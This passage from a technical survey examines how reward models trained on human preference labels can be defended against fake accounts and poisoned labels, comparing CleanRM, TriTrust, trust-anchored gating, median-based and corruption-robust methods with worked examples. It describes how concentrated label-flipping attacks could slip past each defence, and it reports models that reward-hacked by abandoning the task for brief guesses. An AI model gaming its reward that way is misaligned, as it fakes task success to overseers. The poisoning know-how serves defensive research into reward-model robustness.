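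Concentrated attacks can also break the assumption about μ + ν. If sybils supply more than half of the labels on some group of answers and always reverse the truth, both rates exceed one half. CleanRM can't represent this because it keeps the sum of its estimates below 1. The published results are therefore good evidence that the method protects against careless raters whose mistakes are spread across the data, but much weaker evidence that it protects against an attacker who picks a target the vetted set barely covers.

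CleanRM also ignores who supplied each label, although an attacker's accounts often share a pattern that no single label reveals.

### Trusting, ignoring and reversing raters

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do use rater identities. Their method, TriTrust, gives each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and puts the probability that this rater prefers A to B at

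$$\text{logistic}\bigl(\alpha_k\,(r_A - r_B)\bigr).$$

Training fits the trust values and the reward model together. A rater's trust value rises if their choices agree with the model's current scores and moves toward zero if they choose at random. If they consistently disagree, the value becomes negative and each of their votes counts for the other answer, so a consistent liar is as informative as an honest rater.

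The researchers tested this in simulated robot tasks with three reliable raters and one who always favoured the worse behaviour. On the Sweep-Into task, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. A standard method that treats all raters alike stayed near zero.

However, it is impossible to tell from the choices alone who is lying. If every score and every trust value changes sign, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities, so the data fit three honest raters and one liar just as well as one honest rater and three liars. TriTrust resolves this ambiguity by starting all raters with equal trust and all scores at zero. The first training step is then an ordinary vote count, so the majority determines the signs, and later steps reinforce them.

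In 200 simulated runs, TriTrust found the right direction every time with three reliable raters and one hostile one, and failed every time with one reliable rater and three hostile ones. In a test with ten raters, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones and in about half when the numbers were equal, and it chose the wrong direction when hostile raters were the majority.

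This is a serious weakness against sybils, because an attacker can keep opening accounts until they are the majority. TriTrust then does worse than an ordinary vote. Suppose A's true score is 1 higher than B's, so honest raters choose A 73% of the time and hostile ones choose it 27% of the time. With one honest rater and three hostile ones, a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of −0.47, while TriTrust would reverse the honest rater's votes and reach −1. With three honest raters and one hostile one, the same mechanism raises the gap from +0.47 to the correct +1.

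Trusted comparisons can remove the ambiguity, and Hosseini and colleagues name such external anchors as future work. Very few would be enough to fix the direction. If vetted raters choose correctly 73% of the time, the majority of 21 vetted comparisons gives the right direction about 99% of the time, however many sybils there are. In the experiments, large random score gaps at the start often locked in whichever direction they favoured. Starting from scores learned on the vetted set might therefore lock in the right direction, though nobody has tested this.

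Fixing the direction doesn't stop a sybil that labels honestly most of the time. An account that reverses one comparison in twenty still agrees with the scores on nearly all of them, so it keeps a high trust value and the few it reverses get almost full weight. TriTrust gives each rater a single trust value, so it can't represent a rater who is reliable except on one subject.

Reversing labels is also risky when some of the labels judged wrong are correct. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One treated a label as wrong when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with it. Yeh and Li then either removed or reversed those labels, trained Llama3-8B with DPO and scored its answers with another reward model.

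| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal had the highest average of all 13 methods on every dataset, while reversal did worse than no cleaning on three of the four. The scores come from a reward model that may share the committee's preferences, so they may overstate the benefit. Shared preferences are less likely to explain the gap between removal and reversal. Removing a correct label only loses evidence, whereas reversing it also adds false evidence. Reversing a rater's labels makes sense only with strong evidence that the rater is consistently hostile.

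### Crediting untrusted votes only after a trusted check

Another option is to keep the trusted and untrusted signals separate until the policy is trained, then combine them. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that the obvious way to combine them, giving the untrusted signal a small weight, can fail even when nobody is cheating.

Reward hacking occurs when a model finds an easy way to earn reward without doing the intended task. In experiments on this problem, the main reward was for correct answers to mathematics problems or working programs, and a second reward was for something easier, such as brevity. Models trained on the sum of the two rewards often abandoned the main task. When the second reward was for brevity, Qwen3-4B learned to give a bare guess about nine tokens long. It solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63% when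 trained on correctness alone.

Reducing the second reward's weight delayed this collapse but did not reliably prevent it. In another task, the second reward went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. At every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers nearly 100% of the time. A weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in the larger Qwen3-4B on this task, but not on the brevity task.

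The training algorithm explains why a small weight may not help. GRPO, which Li and colleagues used, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight sampled answers are wrong, and two of them are brief. With a weight of $w$ on brevity, the brief answers get a reward of $w$ and the others get 0. The average is $w/4$ and the standard deviation is $0.43w$, so each brief answer ends up with

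$$\frac{w - w/4}{0.43\,w} \approx 1.7,$$

whatever the value of $w$. On prompts where the trusted signal doesn't distinguish between answers, the untrusted signal has full influence however small its weight.

Trust-Anchored Gating, the method Li and colleagues propose, gives no credit for the second reward unless the answer also earns the first. With a trusted reward $R_T$ and an untrusted reward $R_U$, each 0 or 1, the combined reward is

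$$R_T\,\frac{1 + c\,R_U}{1 + c}.$$

At the paper's setting of $c$ = 1, an answer that passes both checks earns 1, one that passes only the trusted check earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. After training with this gated reward on the brevity task, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems, about five percentage points fewer than after training on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter.

A developer could use the same gate for user votes, with the vetted signal as $R_T$. Fake votes could then never raise the reward of an answer that fails the trusted check. This would prevent the kind of dilution that OpenAI described after rolling back its GPT-4o update, provided the trusted check detects flattery. But sybils would keep full influence over the choice among answers that pass. If all eight answers pass and the votes favour two of them, the rewards are 1 and 0.5, and the normalisation again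 gives the favoured answers an advantage of about 1.7. Honest voters would also be unable to rescue a good answer that the check wrongly rejects.

The gate also works best with a check that gives a clear yes or no, such as a test suite for a program. For a poem or personal advice, the trusted signal would itself be a reward model with a pass mark, which would bring back all the uncertainty about the reference.

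Li and colleagues choose the trusted signal automatically. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and select the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause larger changes. This method selected correctness in every setting they tested, though they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. An attacker with fake accounts could exploit the method by voting for something the model already tends to do, because the resulting reward would change the model little and might be selected. When the threat is fake accounts, it is better to choose the trusted signal by where its labels came from.

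### The measured cost of a strong anchor

Few experiments vary an anchor's strength on a neural reward model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did so in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* while studying weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller, less accurate model's labels. The errors in those labels were the smaller model's mistakes, not an attacker's.

Their reference was a frozen copy of the large model, taken before this training. The penalty limited how far the model's internal representations of each answer could drift from the reference's, but it didn't constrain the scores themselves. They tried penalty coefficients of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. Each reduction improved accuracy, both on the dataset used for training and on two others the model hadn't seen.

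The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the large model was than the small model that taught it, when both were Llama models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. These results don't mean that using no anchor is best.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
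| Penalty on changes to representations, 10⁻⁴ | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

A weak anchor did better than no anchor on all three datasets, just as a weak prior did better than no prior in the simulations with Bradley–Terry scores. The lowest coefficient tested was 10⁻⁴, so an even weaker anchor might have done better. The anchor in the second row also helped. It is the closest to the quadratic penalty in the earlier proofs because it pulls the model's weights toward their starting values.

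The coefficients can't be compared with the values of λ for score tables, because they multiply a different kind of distance. Still, a developer who wants firm protection against sybils needs a strong anchor, and stronger anchors gave less accurate reward models in this experiment. The reference was a general language model rather than a set of vetted judgements, and a better reference might allow a stronger anchor with the same loss of accuracy.

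After tuning, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.61 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. The failure persisted across the anchor strengths and layers the researchers tried.

### Choosing the strength with trusted data

A developer can set the anchor strength by training with several values of λ and keeping the one that best predicts a second set of vetted comparisons. This second set must be separate from the comparisons used to fit the reference, or the test will favour a strong anchor simply because the reference was fitted to the same comparisons. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues had earlier used a trusted validation set in a similar way, to choose among saved versions of a reward model.

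Untrusted data is unsuitable for choosing λ. If sybils supply the same share of the validation set as of the training set, the model that best predicts the validation votes will be one that has learned the attack. For a table of scores with plenty of data, that means λ = 0. Pan and colleagues selected their models on labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels, which is realistic for random noise but would be dangerous against an attacker.

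Even trusted validation can miss attacks and bad references, because it normally measures average accuracy and they affect particular subjects. The example below mixes the two earlier Bradley–Terry cases, in which honest raters favour A by 70 to 30. Some questions have 30% sybils and a correct reference, and the rest have no sybils and a wrong reference. The developer chooses the single λ with the lowest average loss on vetted comparisons.

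| Questions under attack | Chosen λ | Gap on attacked questions | Gap where the reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | −0.35 |

When attacks and bad references are both common, tuning the anchor's strength by validation keeps A ahead everywhere. When attacks are rare, tuning leaves the anchor too weak to stop them, because corrupting a tiny share of the data barely changes the average loss and so gives the developer almost no reason to strengthen the anchor. When bad references are rare, tuning makes the anchor strong enough to overrule the honest majority on the questions that have them.

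Measuring the loss on each group of questions separately works better. A developer who minimised the loss on whichever group did worse would choose λ = 0.12 in all three cases, and A would lead by 0.25 on every question. This requires many vetted comparisons from every group. In the middle row of the table, it takes about 900 vetted comparisons to distinguish the chosen λ from no anchor by two standard errors. A developer who needed that many for each of fifty subjects would have to vet 45,000.

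### Who decides what counts as clean

A vetted label is often one side of a disagreement, though the word "clean" makes it sound like a fact. Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with two replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy and reassurance. They say neither quality is always more important, but their example treats the practical reply as the true preference, so a rater who values sympathy counts as a source of noise. CleanRM would then learn to correct that rater's labels, although the rater made no mistake.

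The trusted labels in these experiments also come from less authoritative sources than the name suggests. CleanRM's vetted labels for UltraFeedback are scores from GPT-4. Yeh and Li's committee consists of reward models picked from a public leaderboard, so its labels depend on whatever data their developers used. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods under controlled conditions, but in a deployed system they would mean discarding human opinions based on the output of one company's model.

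A small trusted group can omit whole communities by chance. If 2% of users share a particular religion or disability, a random group of 40 vetted raters has a 45% chance of including none of them. With 200 raters, the chance falls to about 2%, but the expected number from that community is only four. Real vetted groups are rarely random samples, since developers tend to choose their own staff or contractors who work in one language. If the reference is wrong on questions that matter mainly to the missing community, a strong anchor can override the honest majority of that community's annotators. The validation set won't show the error if it omits the same community.

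The harm depends on the method. A quadratic penalty weakens a dissenting group's votes. Filtering can delete them, and TriTrust could reverse them if the group's members consistently disagree with everyone else on the comparisons they label. Reversal would be worse for sincere dissenters than exclusion, because each additional vote they cast would count toward the answer they oppose.

A developer can reduce these problems by recruiting vetted raters from each affected group and recording how they split instead of forcing one correct label on each question. If the vetted raters split 60–40, the reference would have only a small gap between the two answers, which honest voters in the large set could overcome more easily, but so could sybils. The developer therefore has to decide, for each subject, whether to leave contested questions open to outside votes or to set a firmer default because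 of the risk of manipulation. Publishing the vetted comparisons would let outsiders challenge that decision, but it would also show attackers where the reference is weakest.

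## Medians and pessimistic estimates that need no trusted reference

A developer who doubts the vetted raters may prefer a method that gives no rater special status. Researchers have proved guarantees for several such methods, which use medians, discard the worst-fitting comparisons, or estimate the reward cautiously.

### What it costs to make lying pointless

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who care about the outcome. Each of $k$ labelers has their own reward function and answers $n$ comparisons, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all of them. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by answering as if they had a different reward function. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the reward that policy π truly gives labeler $i$, $D_i$ for that labeler's honest answers,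 $\tilde D_i$ for false ones, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's. The definition requires, on average over the randomness in the labels,

$$J_i\bigl(\hat\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\bigr) \;\ge\; J_i\bigl(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\bigr),$$

whatever the other labelers submit.

Ordinary methods that add up rewards fail this test. Suppose answer A has 0.5 of each of two features, and answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. One labeler values only the first feature and another values only the second. A gives them a total reward of 1 and B gives 0.75, so A wins. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises that labeler's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which a single liar drives the average reward from near its maximum to almost zero, but only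 by claiming preferences as strong as everyone else's combined.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that rules out such lies completely, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the achievable average reward, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. With three or more possible winners, the only voting rules that never reward a lie are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter decides. Rules that involve chance can also avoid rewarding lies, but only if they choose by lottery among dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed options.

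A dictator can be a poor choice even when one answer would satisfy everyone almost fully. For example, 40 labelers might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The second choice gives an average reward of nearly 1, but any dictator picks their own favourite, which gives an average of about 1/40.

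### A cautious median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method under which lying gains little. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit without a penalty. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and it works as follows:

1. Fit one list of weights to each labeler's comparisons.
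2. Surround each list with a region of other weights that the labeler's data can't rule out.
3. Take the median across labelers separately for each feature, for every combination of weights those regions allow.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The proof also assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each feature's median weight is positive or negative. A labeler who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because making a positive weight larger can't change the sign of the median. The assumption is strong for text, since adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer.

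Leaving out constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most about $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, and the policy falls short of the best average reward by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The coverage factors κ and κ\* are small when a labeler's comparisons vary along the relevant features. The relevant features for κ\* are only those of the best policy, but κ has to cover every possible policy because a liar might steer training toward any of them.

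More labelers reduce the first term of the shortfall but increase the second, so each labeler must judge more comparisons as the group grows. With 10 features, 40 labelers and all the omitted factors set to 1, the first term is 0.5. Reducing the second to 0.5 takes 64,000 comparisons from each labeler.

The first term also depends on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their average as the group grows. This fails when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −2. The average is −0.2, so the policy with the highest average reward avoids the feature. But the median stays at +1 however many labelers join, so the method follows the majority even though the minority feels twice as strongly.

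### One person with many accounts

A method is strategyproof if no labeler in a fixed list can gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who can open extra accounts doesn't need to misreport. Suppose 60 labelers want more of some feature and 40 want less. The median favours more, and none of the 40 can change that by misreporting. But if one of them opens 21 extra accounts and gives their sincere opinion from each, as a strategyproof method encourages, the count becomes 61 to 60 in favour of less.

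Preventing this requires a rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice. By Conitzer and Yokoo's result, when no option has special status, such a rule can do little except follow a unanimous vote or choose at random.

The definition also models lying as answering consistently with a false reward function. It doesn't cover an attacker who reverses a few carefully chosen labels and answers the rest honestly, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

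### Trimming a corrupted dataset

Another kind of guarantee assumes a limit on the number of corrupted comparisons rather than dishonest people, so it holds however many accounts a sybil attacker uses. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) say that *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, first posted in 2024, is the first work to prove such guarantees for training on a fixed set of human comparisons. They assume an attacker who inspects all $N$ comparisons and then changes the labels, the answers or both in up to $\varepsilon N$ of them.

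The reward model trains on the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons that fit it best. The software discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ comparisons that fit the current scores worst, refits to the rest, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The developer must supply $\varepsilon$ in advance.

How well this works depends on coverage, or how much the compared answers differ along each feature. Uniform coverage requires the data to vary by at least ξ in every direction in feature space. A weaker condition requires variation only in the directions that matter for the policy the developer hopes to match. If that policy never writes poetry, a dataset without poems can satisfy the weaker condition but not uniform coverage.

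With enough data, the loss in reward caused by corruption is of order $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ under uniform coverage, where the exponent approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Under the weaker condition, the loss is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Mandal and colleagues also reach $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ by adding another coverage condition and using an algorithm that learns both the best achievable reward and how it changes with the scores. The table shows these rates without the constants, which differ between the theorems.

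| Corrupted share | Uniform coverage | With the added condition, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Weaker condition, $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Under the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate, halving the damage requires cutting the corrupted share to a sixteenth of its size. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rate to several agents trained together but doesn't improve it.

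The uniform-coverage bound grows with $\varepsilon/\xi$, and the theorem requires $\xi$ to be at least $5\varepsilon$. Suppose every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, and some feature differs by 1 in a share $w$ of the comparisons and by 0 in the rest. Then $\xi$ can't exceed $w$, so the theorem applies only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the comparisons that involve the feature. If 90 comparisons out of 30,000 involve it, the theorem tolerates 18 corrupted ones. Wu and colleagues reversed about 90 labels aimed at a single answer, and a similar trimming defence failed to stop them. Such a concentrated attack probably falls outside the theorem's conditions.

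The model also assumes that all honest raters share one true reward function. If 10% of raters sincerely disagree with the others and the developer sets ε at 10%, the trimming may discard the dissenting raters' comparisons instead of the fake ones.

### The reference inside a pessimistic estimate

Under the weaker coverage condition, Mandal and colleagues keep every reward that explains the data nearly as well as the best fit, then look for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over a reference policy. They subtract the reference policy's reward because comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, not to defend against attackers, but the subtraction can still determine the outcome.

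For single answers to prompts, the method keeps any reward whose average log-likelihood is within

$$6\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \;+\; \text{(a term that shrinks with more data)}$$

of the best fit. A reward that rates all answers equally has an average log-likelihood of −log 2, or about −0.69, and no fit can score above zero. Such a reward therefore stays in the set whenever $6\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is at least 0.69. With the 4,096 features of a typical hidden state, that happens once ε reaches 0.18%.

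If every answer might be equally good, no policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy, so the pessimistic method gives no reason to leave it. This happens when a developer allows for even a small attack on a model with many features. The constant 6 comes from a proof and may be larger than necessary. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and list tests on large language models as future work.

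### Why half is the limit

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies how many colluding voters a ranking algorithm can tolerate. Honest voters all follow the same Bradley–Terry scores, and hostile voters know those scores, the algorithm and every honest vote. The paper proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the scores once half the voters are hostile, because the same votes could then have come from two different sets of true scores, with the honest and hostile roles exchanged. TriTrust faces the same ambiguity when it decides which raters to reverse.

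A filter based on medians is designed for cases where fewer than half of the voters are fake. For each object, the algorithm checks every pattern of wins and losses against the other objects and flags voters whose answers lie far from the median voter's. It removes flagged voters only if many are flagged for the same pattern, so a single eccentric voter keeps their votes. However, the filter could also remove a sincere minority with shared opinions, because they would look like a bloc of fake voters.

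This limit is higher than the one-third limit for voting rules because the honest voters here have the same underlying preferences. In an election, honest voters may split almost evenly, and sybils can then join the smaller side.

With 1,000 objects and 30% hostile voters, the proven guarantee applies only if more than 30,000 voters compare each chosen pair. Preference datasets have far fewer voters per pair. Fewer than 30,000 may be enough, since the proof doesn't show that so many are necessary.

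### When pooled training rewards honesty

Ordinary pooled training turns out to be closer to strategyproof than the earlier examples suggest. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from what the trained model does for people. Let $\alpha$ be the difference in features between two answers, and let θ be the fitted weights. The model's impact is

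$$\psi(\theta) = \text{average of } \alpha\,\bigl(\text{logistic}(\alpha\cdot\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

over the choices it will face in use. A person with true weights $\theta_n$ then gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta)$ compared with a model that chooses at random. The formula assumes that the model picks each answer as often as the scores predict, which corresponds to β = 1 in the KL analysis.

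If the training questions resemble those in use and each labeler supplies a fixed share of the labels on every question, the impact of pooled training is the weighted average of the impacts each labeler's reports would produce alone. A labeler can therefore shift the average by exaggerating. Someone whose true score gap is 1 should choose A about 73% of the time. If they supply 10% of the labels on that pair and choose A every time, the pooled share for A rises by 2.7 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every labeler gains by overstating the strength of their preferences, and that overstating more always gains more.

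Labelers can't gain by exaggerating if they always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, because their labels then show only its direction. Pooled training becomes strategyproof in this limit, and the model behaves as if it picked a labeler at random for each question and followed that person's choice. Real labelers approach the limit only when they are decisive on every question. The paper's bound on the remaining difference depends on each labeler's smallest preference gap, so the bound weakens if a labeler is nearly indifferent on even one question.

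A random labeler can be a bad guide for the same reason a dictator can. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in average welfare has no upper limit when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because opinions didn't follow this pattern.

Strategyproofness again gives no protection against extra accounts, whose labels may all match their owner's real preference.

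The paper also gives an exact formula for the effect of a quadratic penalty toward zero, known as an ℓ2 penalty. With anchor strength λ and fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the penalty shifts the impact by

$$-\lambda\,\hat\theta.$$

The same derivation with a reference $\theta_0$ gives a shift of $-\lambda(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$. The anchor therefore changes person $n$'s welfare by $-\lambda\,\theta_n\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$. This lowers welfare for people whose preferences align with the learned departure from the reference, $\hat\theta-\theta_0$, and raises it for people whose preferences point the opposite way.

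If 70% of the labels on a pair favour A and the reference is zero, then at λ = 0.1 the fitted gap is 0.58 and the model chooses A 64.2% of the time, 5.8 points less than the labels imply. At λ = 1 it loses 16 of the 20 points between 70% and an even split. The $2\varepsilon G/\lambda$ bound limits how much sybils can change the scores, while this formula gives how far the same λ pulls the model away from honest people's labels.

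An anchor reduces what a labeler gains by exaggerating but doesn't eliminate it. At λ = 0.1, the labeler who gained 2.7 points by always choosing A would still gain about 1.9. The proof that pooled training becomes strategyproof covers only the unpenalised fit, so it doesn't automatically apply to an anchored one.

### The median and the anchor under the same attack

Suppose a developer fits a separate reward model to each annotator and combines their estimates of the score gap between A and B. Honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with a median of 1. Ten fake accounts report −5. The table compares a question covered by 100 honest annotators with one covered by only four. The anchored rows use Tournesol's regularised median with $L$ = 0.1, pulled toward different references. The figures are worked examples.

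| Rule | 100 honest | 100 honest, 10 fake | 4 honest | 4 honest, 10 fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | −3.29 |
| Plain median | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −5.00 |
| Median anchored at 0 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| Median anchored at +1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Median anchored at −1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | −0.60 | −1.60 |

The fake accounts barely move the plain median on the well-covered question, so an anchor adds almost nothing there, and even a badly wrong reference does little harm. On the thinly covered question, the fake accounts outnumber the honest ones and determine the plain median. A neutral anchor prevents most of the movement but still leaves B ahead, while a correct reference keeps A ahead. A wrong reference puts B ahead on that question even when all four annotators are honest and none prefers B.

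Enough fake accounts can overwhelm even a correct anchor. Sixty of them on the thinly covered question would pull the median anchored at +1 down to −4.6.

Capping the weight of untrusted accounts helps both methods. If the fake accounts together counted as only three votes, the plain median on the four-person question would be 0.25, and A would stay ahead without any anchor. The median anchored at zero would do slightly worse, at 0.10. But the cap requires knowing which accounts to trust. A plain median also still needs an anchor on questions that no honest annotator has answered, because otherwise the fake accounts can set any score they like.
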